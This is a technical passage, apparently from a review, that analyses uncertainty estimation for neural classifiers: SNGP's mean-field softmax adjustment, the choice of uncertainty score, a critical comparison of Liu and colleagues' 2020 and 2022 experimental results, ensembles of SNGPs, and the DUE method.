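Ten samples give a noisy answer, however. If three classes have mean logits of 4, 1 and 0 and an independent variance of 10 each, the exact average probability of the top class is 0.64. An estimate from ten samples has a typical error of about 0.12, so the same input could easily get 0.55 on one run and 0.75 on the next. A thousand samples reduce the error to about 0.01. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that every sample needs one random draw per class. They estimate that, for a fixed total number of draws, the error (measured by KL divergence) grows in proportion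 to the number of classes.

### The mean-field adjustment with two classes

The alternative is the mean-field adjustment, which divides the logits by a factor that grows with their variance $v$:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda v}}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{8} \approx 0.39$$

Liu and colleagues left this formula for future work in 2020. By 2022 they had tried both the formula and sampling, and found that the two performed similarly. They used the formula in their experiments because it also suits systems where sampling is difficult.

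The two-class version is older, and David MacKay used it for neural networks in 1992. With two classes there is one logit $g$, which the logistic function $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ converts to a probability. The logistic function closely resembles the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ is much easier to average over a Gaussian.

Stretching $\Phi$ horizontally until it has the same slope as $\sigma$ at zero makes the two curves closely match. The slope of $\sigma(g)$ there is $1/4$, and the slope of $\Phi(\sqrt{\lambda}\,g)$ is $\sqrt{\lambda}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. These are equal when $\lambda = \pi/8$, and the two curves then never differ by more than 0.018.

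Now let $Z$ be a standard normal variable, independent of $g$. By definition, $\Phi(\sqrt{\lambda}\,g)$ is the probability that $Z \le \sqrt{\lambda}\,g$. Averaging over $g$ gives the probability that $Z - \sqrt{\lambda}\,g \le 0$. This difference is Gaussian with mean $-\sqrt{\lambda}\,m$ and variance $1+\lambda v$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(g)\right] \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}\,m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda v}}\right) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\lambda v}}\right).$$

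The last step changes $\Phi$ back to the logistic function. Mucsányi and colleagues note that this step is optional, since computers can evaluate $\Phi$ directly, but it improves the approximation in practice. They suggest that the logistic function better matches the thick tails of the original curve.

In the opening example, the logits 0 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9. For a Gaussian with this mean and variance, the formula divides the mean logit by 2.13 and gives a probability of 0.80.

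### More than two classes

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the formula to $C$ classes. They built on Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, who had derived the main steps without applying them to the uncertainty of classifiers. The derivation rewrites the softmax in terms of pairwise comparisons:

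$$\text{softmax}_k(g) = \left(2 - C + \sum_{i\neq k}\frac{1}{\sigma(g_k-g_i)}\right)^{-1}$$

The mean-field step replaces each $\sigma(g_k-g_i)$ with its average. This is an approximation because the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. The simplest version then fixes every logit except $g_k$ at its mean and applies the two-class formula to each comparison. The terms recombine into an ordinary softmax with the logits divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda v_k}$, which is the formula SNGP uses.

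Fixing the other logits discards their variance. A second version of the formula includes it by using the variance of the difference $g_k-g_i$, which is $v_k+v_i$ if the logits are independent. A third version also subtracts twice their covariance. Lu and colleagues found that the simplest version worked as well as the other two in their experiments, and they left the size of the approximation error to later work.

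To illustrate the error, the table gives the probability of the top class for mean logits of 4, 1 and 0, when all three logits are independent and have the same variance.

| Variance of each logit | SNGP's formula | Formula with both variances | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

SNGP's formula leaves the model somewhat too confident at moderate variances. As the variance grows, all the columns approach 1/3, which means equal probability for every class.

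With one shared variance, using both variances is the same as doubling $v$ in SNGP's formula, so tuning the scale of the variance can compensate for the difference. It can also compensate for the choice of $\lambda$, which some researchers set to $3/\pi^2$, or about 0.30, instead of $\pi/8$.

With a shared variance, the formula divides every logit of an input by the same number, so their order stays the same and the predicted class never changes. The adjustment works like temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant (the temperature), except that each input gets its own temperature. Since $\sqrt{1+\lambda v}$ is never below 1, the adjustment can reduce confidence but never raise it, so it cannot correct an underconfident model. Lu and colleagues include a separate global temperature that can correct underconfidence.

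When each class has its own variance, the predicted class can change, sometimes wrongly. Suppose the mean logits are 2, 1.9 and −3, and the first has a variance of 100 while the others have none. The exact average gives the first class 0.50 and the second 0.49. The simplest formula, after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives them 0.46 and 0.53. It overcorrects the first class because it pulls an uncertain class towards 1/3, even when the class's true average is close to 1/2.

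### Replacing the softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues avoid the multi-class approximation by replacing the softmax. Their model applies $\Phi$ or the logistic function to each logit and divides the results by their sum. The average of $\Phi(g)$ over a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is exactly $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$, so with $\Phi$ the only remaining approximation is to divide the averages by their sum instead of averaging the ratios.

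The same shortcut fails for the softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum. The average of $e^g$ is $e^{m+v/2}$, so if all classes share one variance, the factor $e^{v/2}$ cancels and leaves the plain softmax of the means, with no adjustment for the variance.

On CIFAR-10, both replacements had a lower negative log-likelihood than the softmax for all three methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested, including SNGP. Better averaging explains only part of this improvement, because they also trained the new models with a different loss. That loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and it improved the underlying networks on its own.

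### Ridge, amplitude and the largest possible adjustment

The adjustment has little effect unless the variance can become large. The variance is highest far from the training data, where it reaches about $1/r$ for a ridge of $r$. With a ridge of 1, the formula divides the logits by at most about 1.18. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the confidence can then fall only from 0.94 to 0.90. With a ridge of 0.001, the maximum variance is about 1,000 and the confidence can fall to 0.37.

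The logits should also shrink towards zero far from the data, which lowers confidence regardless of the size of the ridge term. The adjustment therefore matters most for unfamiliar inputs whose logits are still large.

The kernel amplitude also controls the variance. It multiplies the RBF kernel by a constant $a^2$, which changes the function's prior variance from 1 to $a^2$. Liu and colleagues compare its effect to that of a temperature and say that calibration is sensitive to it. They recommend choosing the amplitude by minimizing a proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood, on a small held-out set from the training distribution. The training set is unsuitable because a large network fits it too closely for variance estimates from it to be reliable.

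They also describe the variance as proportional to the amplitude. This is correct if the program multiplies the finished variance by a constant, but not if the constant is part of the kernel. Scaling the random features by $a$ gives

$$\text{variance}(x) = \varphi(x)^\top\left(\frac{r}{a^2}I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top\right)^{-1}\varphi(x),$$

so raising the amplitude has the same effect on the variance as lowering the ridge. It greatly increases the variance far from the data but has much less effect near many training examples.

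The table uses the earlier case of 100 training examples that share one feature vector and have predictions of 0.99. It compares a familiar input, which has that feature vector, to an unfamiliar input far from all the data. Both inputs have logits of 4, 1 and 0, and the ridge is 1.

| Setting | Familiar: variance | Familiar: confidence | Unfamiliar: variance | Unfamiliar: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
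| No amplitude | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Kernel times 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| Finished variance times 1,000 | 503 | 0.39 | 1,000 | 0.37 |

Multiplying the variance by a constant large enough to lower the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs also lowers it too far on familiar ones, because the ridge has already fixed the ratio between the two variances. Held-out data would rule out such a large multiplier, and a smaller one would leave the model almost as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. In that situation, it makes sense to tune the ridge as well.

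The held-out set contains only familiar inputs, so it shows how much adjustment those inputs need but not whether the variance is large enough on unfamiliar ones.

### Does the amplitude affect detection?

Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude generally made little difference to OOD detection. They suggested this was probably because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the uncertainty scores, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same constant. This holds when the score is the final variance, but their main 2022 results use the highest adjusted probability, and that ranking can change with the amplitude.

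For example, a familiar but slightly ambiguous input might have logits of 2, 0 and 0 and a variance of 1. An unfamiliar input might have logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a variance of 10.

| Multiplier on the variance | Confidence, familiar input | Confidence, unfamiliar input | Less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Familiar |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | Unfamiliar |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.37 | Unfamiliar |

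When the multiplier is very small, the ranking is the same as the plain softmax's. As the multiplier becomes very large, the 1 in $\sqrt{1+\lambda v}$ becomes negligible, so the ranking depends on the logits divided by their standard deviation, and changing the multiplier further barely changes the order. The amplitude may have made little difference in the experiments because few pairs of inputs changed places, but the argument about constant scaling does not guarantee this.

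### Choosing an uncertainty score

A single SNGP model produces several scores for ranking inputs by uncertainty. The simplest is the highest class probability, with low values indicating uncertainty. The entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, depends on all the class probabilities. Predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest probability but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. With two classes, the two scores give the same ranking.

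The variance of the logits is a third option. Liu and colleagues also used the Dempster–Shafer score, which they took from a 2018 paper by Murat Sensoy and colleagues:

$$u(x) = \frac{C}{C+\sum_{k}\exp(m_k)}$$

This score uses the exponential of each logit as evidence for that class and is close to 1 when there is little evidence for any class. In the table below, the probabilities include the mean-field adjustment, but the Dempster–Shafer score uses the unadjusted logits.

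| Input | Logits | Variance | Highest probability | Entropy | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 4, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 4, 4, 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar, logits still large | 4, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Far from all the data | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The highest class probability makes the ambiguous input look more suspicious than the third input, even though the third is the unfamiliar one. Entropy happens to order these two correctly, but it also mixes ambiguity between known classes with a lack of relevant data. Either score is reasonable for predicting whether the model's answer is wrong, since both kinds of uncertainty cause errors.

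Variance separates the two familiar inputs from the two unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't account for the predicted classes, so it is as low for the ambiguous input as for the clear one. Liu and colleagues plotted both variance-based and probability-based uncertainty on two-dimensional toy problems and found that the decision boundary influenced the probability-based maps more strongly. They suggested that the variance might be the better measure for calibration and OOD detection, but left the comparison for later.

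The Dempster–Shafer score ignores the variance and relies on the logits shrinking towards zero far from the data. It therefore misses the third input completely. It does use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, but their Dempster–Shafer score is 0.999 instead of 0.05. The usual classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine this level. The score is more meaningful for a GP output layer, whose logits return to zero far from the data, than for an ordinary output layer.

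Liu and colleagues used the Dempster–Shafer score for their 2020 image results. In 2022 they reported the highest probability instead and moved the Dempster–Shafer score to an appendix, so OOD figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. They still found that the Dempster–Shafer score generally detected OOD inputs better. For SNGP on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it gave an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.960 for the highest probability.

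Sampling also makes it possible to compute another score, mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual samples. It is high when the samples' predictions differ and low when they are all the same ambiguous prediction, so it can distinguish a lack of data from ambiguity while still taking the predicted classes into account. The mean-field formula returns only the averaged prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a method that computes its prediction in closed form cannot use such measures unless it also draws samples.

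## 2020 to 2022: what the authors' experiments found

SNGP gives an ordinary network a GP output layer and uses spectral normalization to cap the weights of its hidden layers. The argument for distance awareness implies that a network needs both changes. To test this, Liu and colleagues also trained DNN-GP, which has only the GP output layer, and DNN-SN, which has only spectral normalization and keeps a softmax output layer. In 2020 SNGP clearly beat both on images. When the group repeated the image experiments for the 2022 paper, DNN-GP did about as well as SNGP.

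### Two toy problems

Liu and colleagues tested their network on two-dimensional inputs, where a model's uncertainty can be plotted over the whole input space. They used two datasets, a pair of flat ovals and a pair of interlocking crescents, with 500 training points per class, and kept a third cluster out of training. The network had 12 residual layers of 128 units. For reference, they also fitted an ordinary GP to the raw coordinates, and its uncertainty rose in every direction away from the training points.

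An ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain only near the decision boundary. The boundary also strongly affected DNN-GP's uncertainty, probably because its hidden layers had discarded information not needed for the task. SNGP's uncertainty map looked much like the reference GP's.

The main maps in the 2020 paper were not directly comparable because they showed the variance of the logits for the GP-based models, but a measure based on the predicted probability for the ensemble and dropout. In 2022 Liu and colleagues based every map on the predicted probability and reached the same conclusion.

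These two-dimensional problems suit SNGP well because straight-line distance in the plane is the relevant measure. The network also expands the two coordinates into 128 features, so unlike image networks, it does not have to discard any dimensions.

The one-dimensional regression experiment that compared random features with an exact GP also included an inducing-point GP, which predicted a negative mean in regions without data. Under the inducing-point formula, the mean approaches zero far from all the inducing points, so the negative values probably came from the placement of those points or some other setting. Liu and colleagues say they did not intend the example to show that random features are better.

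### The main tests

The CIFAR experiments used a Wide ResNet 28-10, and the test images included 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues also trained BERT on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services. They used 150 training sentences per service, then tested whether the model could recognize 1,500 requests that no service covers.

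The 2022 paper added a genomics task. A small convolutional network learned to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD inputs came from 60 other classes. The two groups were split by year of discovery, to imitate a classifier that is given sequences from newly discovered bacteria. According to Liu and colleagues, 60% to 80% of the sequences in real samples can come from unknown classes.

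The table gives averages over ten random seeds. A lower ECE and a higher AUROC are better. Each ensemble contains ten networks, or five for genomics.

| Test | Plain network | DNN-SN | DNN-GP | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE (2020) | 0.153 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE (2022) | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE (2020) | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.138 |
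| Corrupted CIFAR-100, ECE (2022) | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC (2022) | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 |
| Corrupted ImageNet, ECE | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| CLINC, ECE | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CLINC, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| Genomics, ECE | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
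| Genomics, AUROC | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 |

### CIFAR in 2020

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP was almost as well calibrated as the ensemble. Spectral normalization alone (DNN-SN) and the Gaussian process output layer alone (DNN-GP) each made calibration slightly worse than the plain network's, so the benefit seemed to come from combining them. Accuracy on the corrupted images was also slightly lower with either change alone (72.5% for DNN-SN and 71.7% for DNN-GP) than for the plain network (72.9%), but SNGP reached 74.6% and the ensemble 77.9%.

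SNGP also scored highest in OOD detection. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUPR was 0.990 with house numbers as the OOD data and 0.905 with CIFAR-100. DNN-GP scored 0.976 and 0.887, and the ensemble scored 0.964 and 0.888.

Among the other GP-based methods, Tran's combination of random features with Monte Carlo dropout came closest to SNGP. Its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 was 0.100, but it needed ten passes per image. DUQ, the single-pass method with a gradient penalty, had an ECE of 0.183.

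The plain network's AUPR of 0.781 against house numbers looks wrong, or at least unusual. Guessing would give about 0.72, and every other method in the comparison scored at least 0.960. In 2022 a plain network of the same design, with the same uncertainty score, had an AUROC of 0.954, which implies an AUPR above 0.9 for this mix of images. The 2020 comparison therefore greatly exaggerates SNGP's advantage over a plain network on this test.

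### Why the 2022 results differ

In the 2022 experiments, DNN-GP and SNGP were nearly tied on CIFAR-10. Their ECEs on corrupted images were 0.100 and 0.099, and DNN-GP was slightly better at detecting house numbers. DNN-SN performed almost the same as the plain network. On CIFAR-100, SNGP scored 0.846 at detecting house numbers and DNN-GP scored 0.835, a gap smaller than the stated spread of about 0.02 in each figure. The output layer therefore accounted for almost all of the improvement on these images, which is not very surprising because the cap on the weights was so loose.

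Liu and colleagues had changed much of the procedure since 2020:

- They measured OOD detection by AUROC instead of AUPR.
- They scored uncertainty by the highest class probability instead of the Dempster–Shafer score.
- They used the mean-field formula instead of averaging ten samples.
- They computed the precision matrix as an exact sum instead of a moving average.
- They tuned the kernel amplitude on held-out data.

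The first two changes cannot explain why the gap closed, since it also closed for accuracy and calibration, which do not depend on them. The 2022 paper also gives results for the old uncertainty score, and they are another near-tie. Against house numbers, DNN-GP had an AUROC of 0.984 and SNGP 0.982. (The paper's main text quotes the 0.984 when discussing SNGP, but the full results show that it belongs to DNN-GP.)

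Stronger baselines are part of the explanation. Between the two papers, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 rose from 72.9% to 79.0% for the plain network, from 71.7% to 79.1% for DNN-GP and from 74.6% to 79.3% for SNGP. The averaging method and the amplitude have little effect on which class gets the highest probability, so either the training or the preparation of the corrupted images must have changed. In 2020 DNN-GP was less accurate on these images than the plain network. In the later paper it matched the plain network, and adding spectral normalization raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

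In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) describe the shared code that Liu's group used for its experiments. They note that machine learning researchers who re-examine published methods often find that a simpler baseline works best, because the original experiments had flawed protocols or too little tuning.

### How much of the calibration gain comes from tuning?

Liu and colleagues tuned the kernel amplitude to 20 for CIFAR-10 and 7.5 for CIFAR-100. This gave SNGP a parameter that, like a temperature, could lower its confidence to match its accuracy, which the plain network lacked. Including a plain network with temperature scaling in the comparison would have shown how much of the gain comes from tuning a single number.

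Another result suggests that the output layer alone is not enough for good calibration. The 2022 experiments included DUQ-GP, which combines the GP output layer with DUQ's gradient penalty. Its ECE was 0.149 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.269 on corrupted CIFAR-100, about the same as the plain network's. The gradient penalty may have cancelled the benefit of the GP layer. DUQ-GP's amplitude may also not have been well tuned, since the published list of tuned values is for SNGP.

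Tuning is a less likely explanation for the improvement in detecting house numbers. With the Dempster–Shafer score, which uses the logits before the variance adjustment, the AUROC rose from 0.954 for the plain network to 0.984 for DNN-GP. One would expect this rise if the GP layer's logits shrink towards zero on unfamiliar images.

### SNGP against the ensemble on CIFAR

In the 2022 results, SNGP and the deep ensemble differed in fairly consistent ways. The ensemble was more accurate (82.5% compared with 80.3% on CIFAR-100) and had a lower negative log-likelihood on clean images. It was also better at near-OOD detection. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.902 for SNGP and 0.893 for the plain network.

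SNGP was better than the ensemble at recognizing images of house numbers as unfamiliar, scoring 0.960 to the ensemble's 0.947 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 to 0.812 when trained on CIFAR-100. It also had a lower negative log-likelihood on corrupted images from both datasets. A single SNGP is therefore a reasonable substitute for an ensemble when the main concern is very unfamiliar or degraded images, but not when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the training data.

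Isotropic maximization (IsoMax+), a method that scores images by their distance from a learned prototype for each class, did better than SNGP at near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.918. But its probabilities were far too low, with an ECE of 0.525 on clean images.

### What happened to the features

Liu and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score that does not use the output layer. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each training class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and measured an input's Mahalanobis distance (a distance that allows for the spread of the features in each direction) to the nearest class. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, this score had an AUROC of 0.891 for the plain network, 0.892 for DNN-SN, 0.767 for DNN-GP and 0.742 for SNGP.

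They suggest that the GP-based models keep background features that have little to do with the classes, and that these features distort the score. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images reduces their influence, and doing so raised SNGP's AUROC to 0.899.

If this explanation is right, the models with a GP layer retained more information about their inputs, as the theory requires. But the GP layer alone produced the effect, while spectral normalization alone left the score unchanged. The GP layer trains together with the hidden layers, so it can affect the features as well as the uncertainty computed from them.

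Retaining this information did not help with the hardest task, telling CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images used in training. Among single networks, the best AUROC was 0.809, from the adjusted distance score on the plain network's features. SNGP had 0.804 with that score and 0.798 with its highest class probability as the score.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment tested whether the method works with a thousand classes. SNGP's accuracy was 76.1%, nearly the same as the plain network's 76.2%. Its ECE was lower, falling from 0.032 to 0.013 on clean images and from 0.103 to 0.045 on corrupted ones. Most of the improvement again came from the output layer. Spectral normalization on its own helped on corrupted images but raised the ECE on clean images to 0.079.

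On ImageNet, SNGP had a slightly lower ECE than the ensemble, but the ensemble was more accurate. Its accuracy was 77.9% on clean images and 44.9% on corrupted ones, where SNGP's was 41.1%. The ensemble also had a lower negative log-likelihood on clean images, at 0.857 compared with SNGP's 0.93. The experiments did not test OOD detection, so they don't show whether SNGP's variance is useful for it with so many classes.

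### Chatbot requests and DNA

Both parts of SNGP contributed on CLINC and on the genomics task. On CLINC, SNGP detected out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.941 for DNN-GP (Gaussian process layer only) and 0.922 for DNN-SN (spectral normalization only). SNGP scored well above the plain network (0.897), but its lead over the ensemble of ten networks (0.964) was smaller than the stated spread of 0.01.

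The CLINC ablation is weaker evidence than it appears. The 2022 paper repeats the 2020 figures, so Liu and colleagues apparently did not rerun these models with their improved procedure. Either change alone raised the ECE above the plain network's 0.024, while both together lowered it to 0.014. The 2020 CIFAR-10 results showed a similar pattern, which disappeared when the group repeated that experiment.

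The training schedule may also matter. Liu and colleagues trained SNGP on CLINC for 40 passes through the data and the original BERT model for 150, and longer training tends to make a network more overconfident.

The negative log-likelihoods on CLINC are hard to interpret. The plain network's value was 3.56, even though it classified 96.5% of the covered requests correctly. If all that loss came from its mistakes, the average loss per mistake would be about 100, which is equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of $e^{-100}$. The figure may include requests outside the 150 services, but those have no correct class. SNGP's much lower value of 1.22 is therefore not clear evidence that its probabilities were better.

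The genomics results are better evidence that spectral normalization can help. They were new in 2022, and for each model the group kept the training step with the lowest validation loss. Spectral normalization alone cut the ECE from 0.049 to 0.025 and raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%. The GP layer alone improved both by less. Each change alone had a similar effect on OOD detection, and combining them worked best.

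Distance preservation may not be the reason, because the theorem does not cover this network. A cap on the weights also limits overfitting, which would explain the gain in accuracy on familiar DNA.

The GP layer's variance probably didn't contribute much either. The tuned amplitude for genomics was 0.001, which leaves the logits almost unadjusted. Most of the GP layer's benefit must then have come from changes to the logits themselves.

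All the methods detected unknown bacteria poorly in absolute terms. SNGP gave an unknown sequence a higher uncertainty score than a known one only about two-thirds of the time, compared with 64% for the plain network.

### Speed

In the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for the ensemble of ten. On CLINC, SNGP took 17.36 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 10.42 for the plain network and 84.46 for the ensemble. SNGP was about six times as fast as the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and about five times as fast on CLINC, and only one network has to be stored.

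SNGP probably doesn't need to take 60% longer than the plain network. Spectral normalization only rescales the weights, so a program can do it once and store the result, but DNN-SN still took 5.20 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, a third more than the plain network. Computing the GP layer's variance takes about a million multiplications per image, compared with several billion for a Wide ResNet 28-10's forward pass.

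The timings also vary for no obvious reason. The plain network took 3.91 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 5.20 on CIFAR-100, although only the output layer differs in size. On CLINC, DNN-GP was slower than SNGP, even though SNGP does everything DNN-GP does and more. The large difference from the ensemble is reliable, but the timings vary too much to give the exact overhead over a plain network.

### Ensembles of SNGPs

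In the conclusion of their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues expected SNGP and ensembling to complement each other. An ensemble accounts for uncertainty about the hidden layers by averaging over several versions of them, whereas SNGP uses one version and ignores that uncertainty. Averaging does not help if every member of the ensemble is overconfident far from the data, but giving each member a distance-aware output layer might fix this.

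In the 2022 experiments, replacing an ensemble of ten plain networks with an ensemble of ten SNGPs lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 0.092 to 0.042 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.146 to 0.064 for CIFAR-100. The OOD detection score for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images, rose from 0.947 to 0.967. The AUROC rose from 0.964 to 0.973 on CLINC and from 0.671 to 0.687 on the genomics task.

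Liu and colleagues attribute the best results to the combination of both parts of SNGP, especially on CIFAR-100. But ensembles of DNN-GP did almost as well on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 0.065 on corrupted images, and marginally better than ensembles of SNGP on CIFAR-10. On these images, then, the GP output layer is the part of SNGP that complements ensembling.

The paper also says that combining SNGP with dropout or ensembling improved every metric on CIFAR compared with a single model, but its own results include exceptions. The worst is SNGP with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100, where the ECE on clean images rose from 0.030 to 0.128. On the plain network, dropout instead lowered the ECE from 0.107 to 0.031.

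Ensembling SNGPs also worsened calibration on other tasks. On clean ImageNet images, the ECE was 0.013 for one SNGP and 0.039 for an ensemble of them. On the genomics task, it rose from 0.019 to 0.049, which was also the ECE of a single plain network.

Underconfidence is a likely cause, because averaging several predictions usually lowers confidence. This helps an overconfident network, but SNGP already lowers the network's confidence, so averaging can lower it too far. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues described a similar problem in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), where they combined ensembles with data augmentation that softens the training labels. Each technique improved calibration on its own, but together they made the model underconfident. Several of these researchers also worked on the 2022 SNGP paper.

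The SNGP figures fit this explanation. Suppose that the single networks are overconfident and the averaged ones underconfident, which ECE alone cannot show. Ensembling on ImageNet then took the plain network from overconfident by 0.032 to underconfident by 0.017, a shift of 0.049. The same shift would take SNGP from overconfident by 0.013 to underconfident by 0.036, and the actual ECE was 0.039. The same calculation gives an ECE of 0.044 for the genomics ensemble, where the actual value was 0.049, and 0.108 for dropout on CIFAR-100, where it was 0.128.

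A smaller variance adjustment might have prevented some of these failures. Liu and colleagues list separate amplitudes for the CIFAR ensembles, which stayed well calibrated, but only one amplitude for ImageNet and none for the combination with dropout. On the genomics task, the amplitude was already so small that reducing it further would hardly have helped. A temperature that can raise as well as lower confidence would be a more general remedy.

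An ensemble of SNGPs had a lower (better) negative log-likelihood than an ensemble of plain networks on every dataset, including ImageNet (0.851 compared with 0.857) and genomics (0.357 compared with 0.373). The claim that the two methods complement each other therefore holds for the overall quality of the probabilities and for OOD detection, but not for calibration unless the finished ensemble is recalibrated. An ensemble of SNGPs also loses the speed advantage that motivated SNGP.

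### Data augmentation

AugMix is a data augmentation method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. Liu and colleagues expected it to work well with a GP output layer, because it teaches the network which changes to an image do not matter.

AugMix had its largest effect on accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised the plain network's accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5% and cut its ECE from 0.153 to 0.035, compared with 0.099 for SNGP without AugMix. AugMix is therefore the more useful of the two changes for someone mainly concerned about noise and blur. SNGP with AugMix lowered the ECE slightly further, to 0.026, and raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.958 to 0.976.

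On CIFAR-100, adding AugMix to SNGP improved its AUROC against house numbers from 0.846 to 0.870 but raised its ECE on clean images from 0.030 to 0.042.

The figures do not clearly support Liu and colleagues' report that AugMix narrowed the gap between SNGP and DNN-GP, which they take as a sign that augmentation and spectral normalization have partly overlapping effects. On CIFAR-10, there was almost no gap even without AugMix. On CIFAR-100 against house numbers, SNGP's lead grew from 0.011 to 0.015 with AugMix, although both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

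## 2021: inducing points in place of random features

SNGP approximates its Gaussian process with a fixed set of random cosines. In 2021 van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which keeps the constrained network but replaces the cosines with inducing points, the learned pseudo-inputs that earlier deep kernel models had used. Their main objection to the cosines was that, with enough training data, the output layer's uncertainty disappears even in regions with no data.

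### Building and training DUE

DUE modifies GPDNN, the 2017 classifier with one GP per class. DUE gives its GPs all 640 features of a Wide ResNet instead of GPDNN's 25, which lowers the risk of feature collapse. The classes share one set of inducing points, but each class has its own length-scale and its own constant mean, the value its logit returns to far from the data.

Training works as follows.

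1. Pass 1,000 randomly chosen training images through the untrained network.
2. Use the k-means algorithm to group their features into as many clusters as there will be inducing points, and place an inducing point at the centre of each cluster.
3. Set the length-scale to the average distance between pairs of these feature vectors.
4. For each batch, apply spectral normalization, compute the GP's predictions and take one gradient step on the network, the inducing points and the GP's other parameters together. The objective is the evidence lower bound from SV-DKL and GPDNN.

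Steps 2 and 3 matter because a badly scaled GP may never start learning. If the length-scale were a tenth of the typical distance between features, the RBF kernel value for two typical images would be $e^{-50}$, and an inducing point would influence almost nothing. With the length-scale equal to the average distance, the kernel value is about $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61.

To make a prediction, DUE draws 32 sets of logits from the GP, applies the softmax to each and averages the results. It uses the entropy of this average as its uncertainty score. As with SNGP's sampling, this needs only one pass through the network.

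DUE is much easier to train than its predecessors. SV-DKL and GPDNN both had to be trained with an ordinary softmax output first, and SV-DKL then used batches of 5,000 images. DUE trains from scratch in batches of 128, with the learning rate, dropout and number of epochs that the Wide ResNet's designers chose for a softmax output.

### Constraining batch normalization

SNGP caps the weights of the convolutions but leaves the batch normalization layers alone. Batch normalization divides each channel of a layer's output by that channel's standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 therefore stretches distances tenfold. The most that the whole layer can stretch a distance is

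$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\text{variance}_i}}\right|,$$

where $i$ runs over the channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured this ratio in 15 ordinary Wide ResNets. It reached about 12, and it was above 1 for 95% of the channels. A cap on the convolutions alone therefore says little about how far the network as a whole can stretch distances.

DUE extends spectral normalization to these layers by shrinking the scales $\gamma$ whenever the maximum exceeds the bound. If the maximum is 12 and the bound is 3, it divides every scale in the layer by 4. The variance estimates fluctuate from batch to batch, which can make training unstable, so DUE averages them over many batches.

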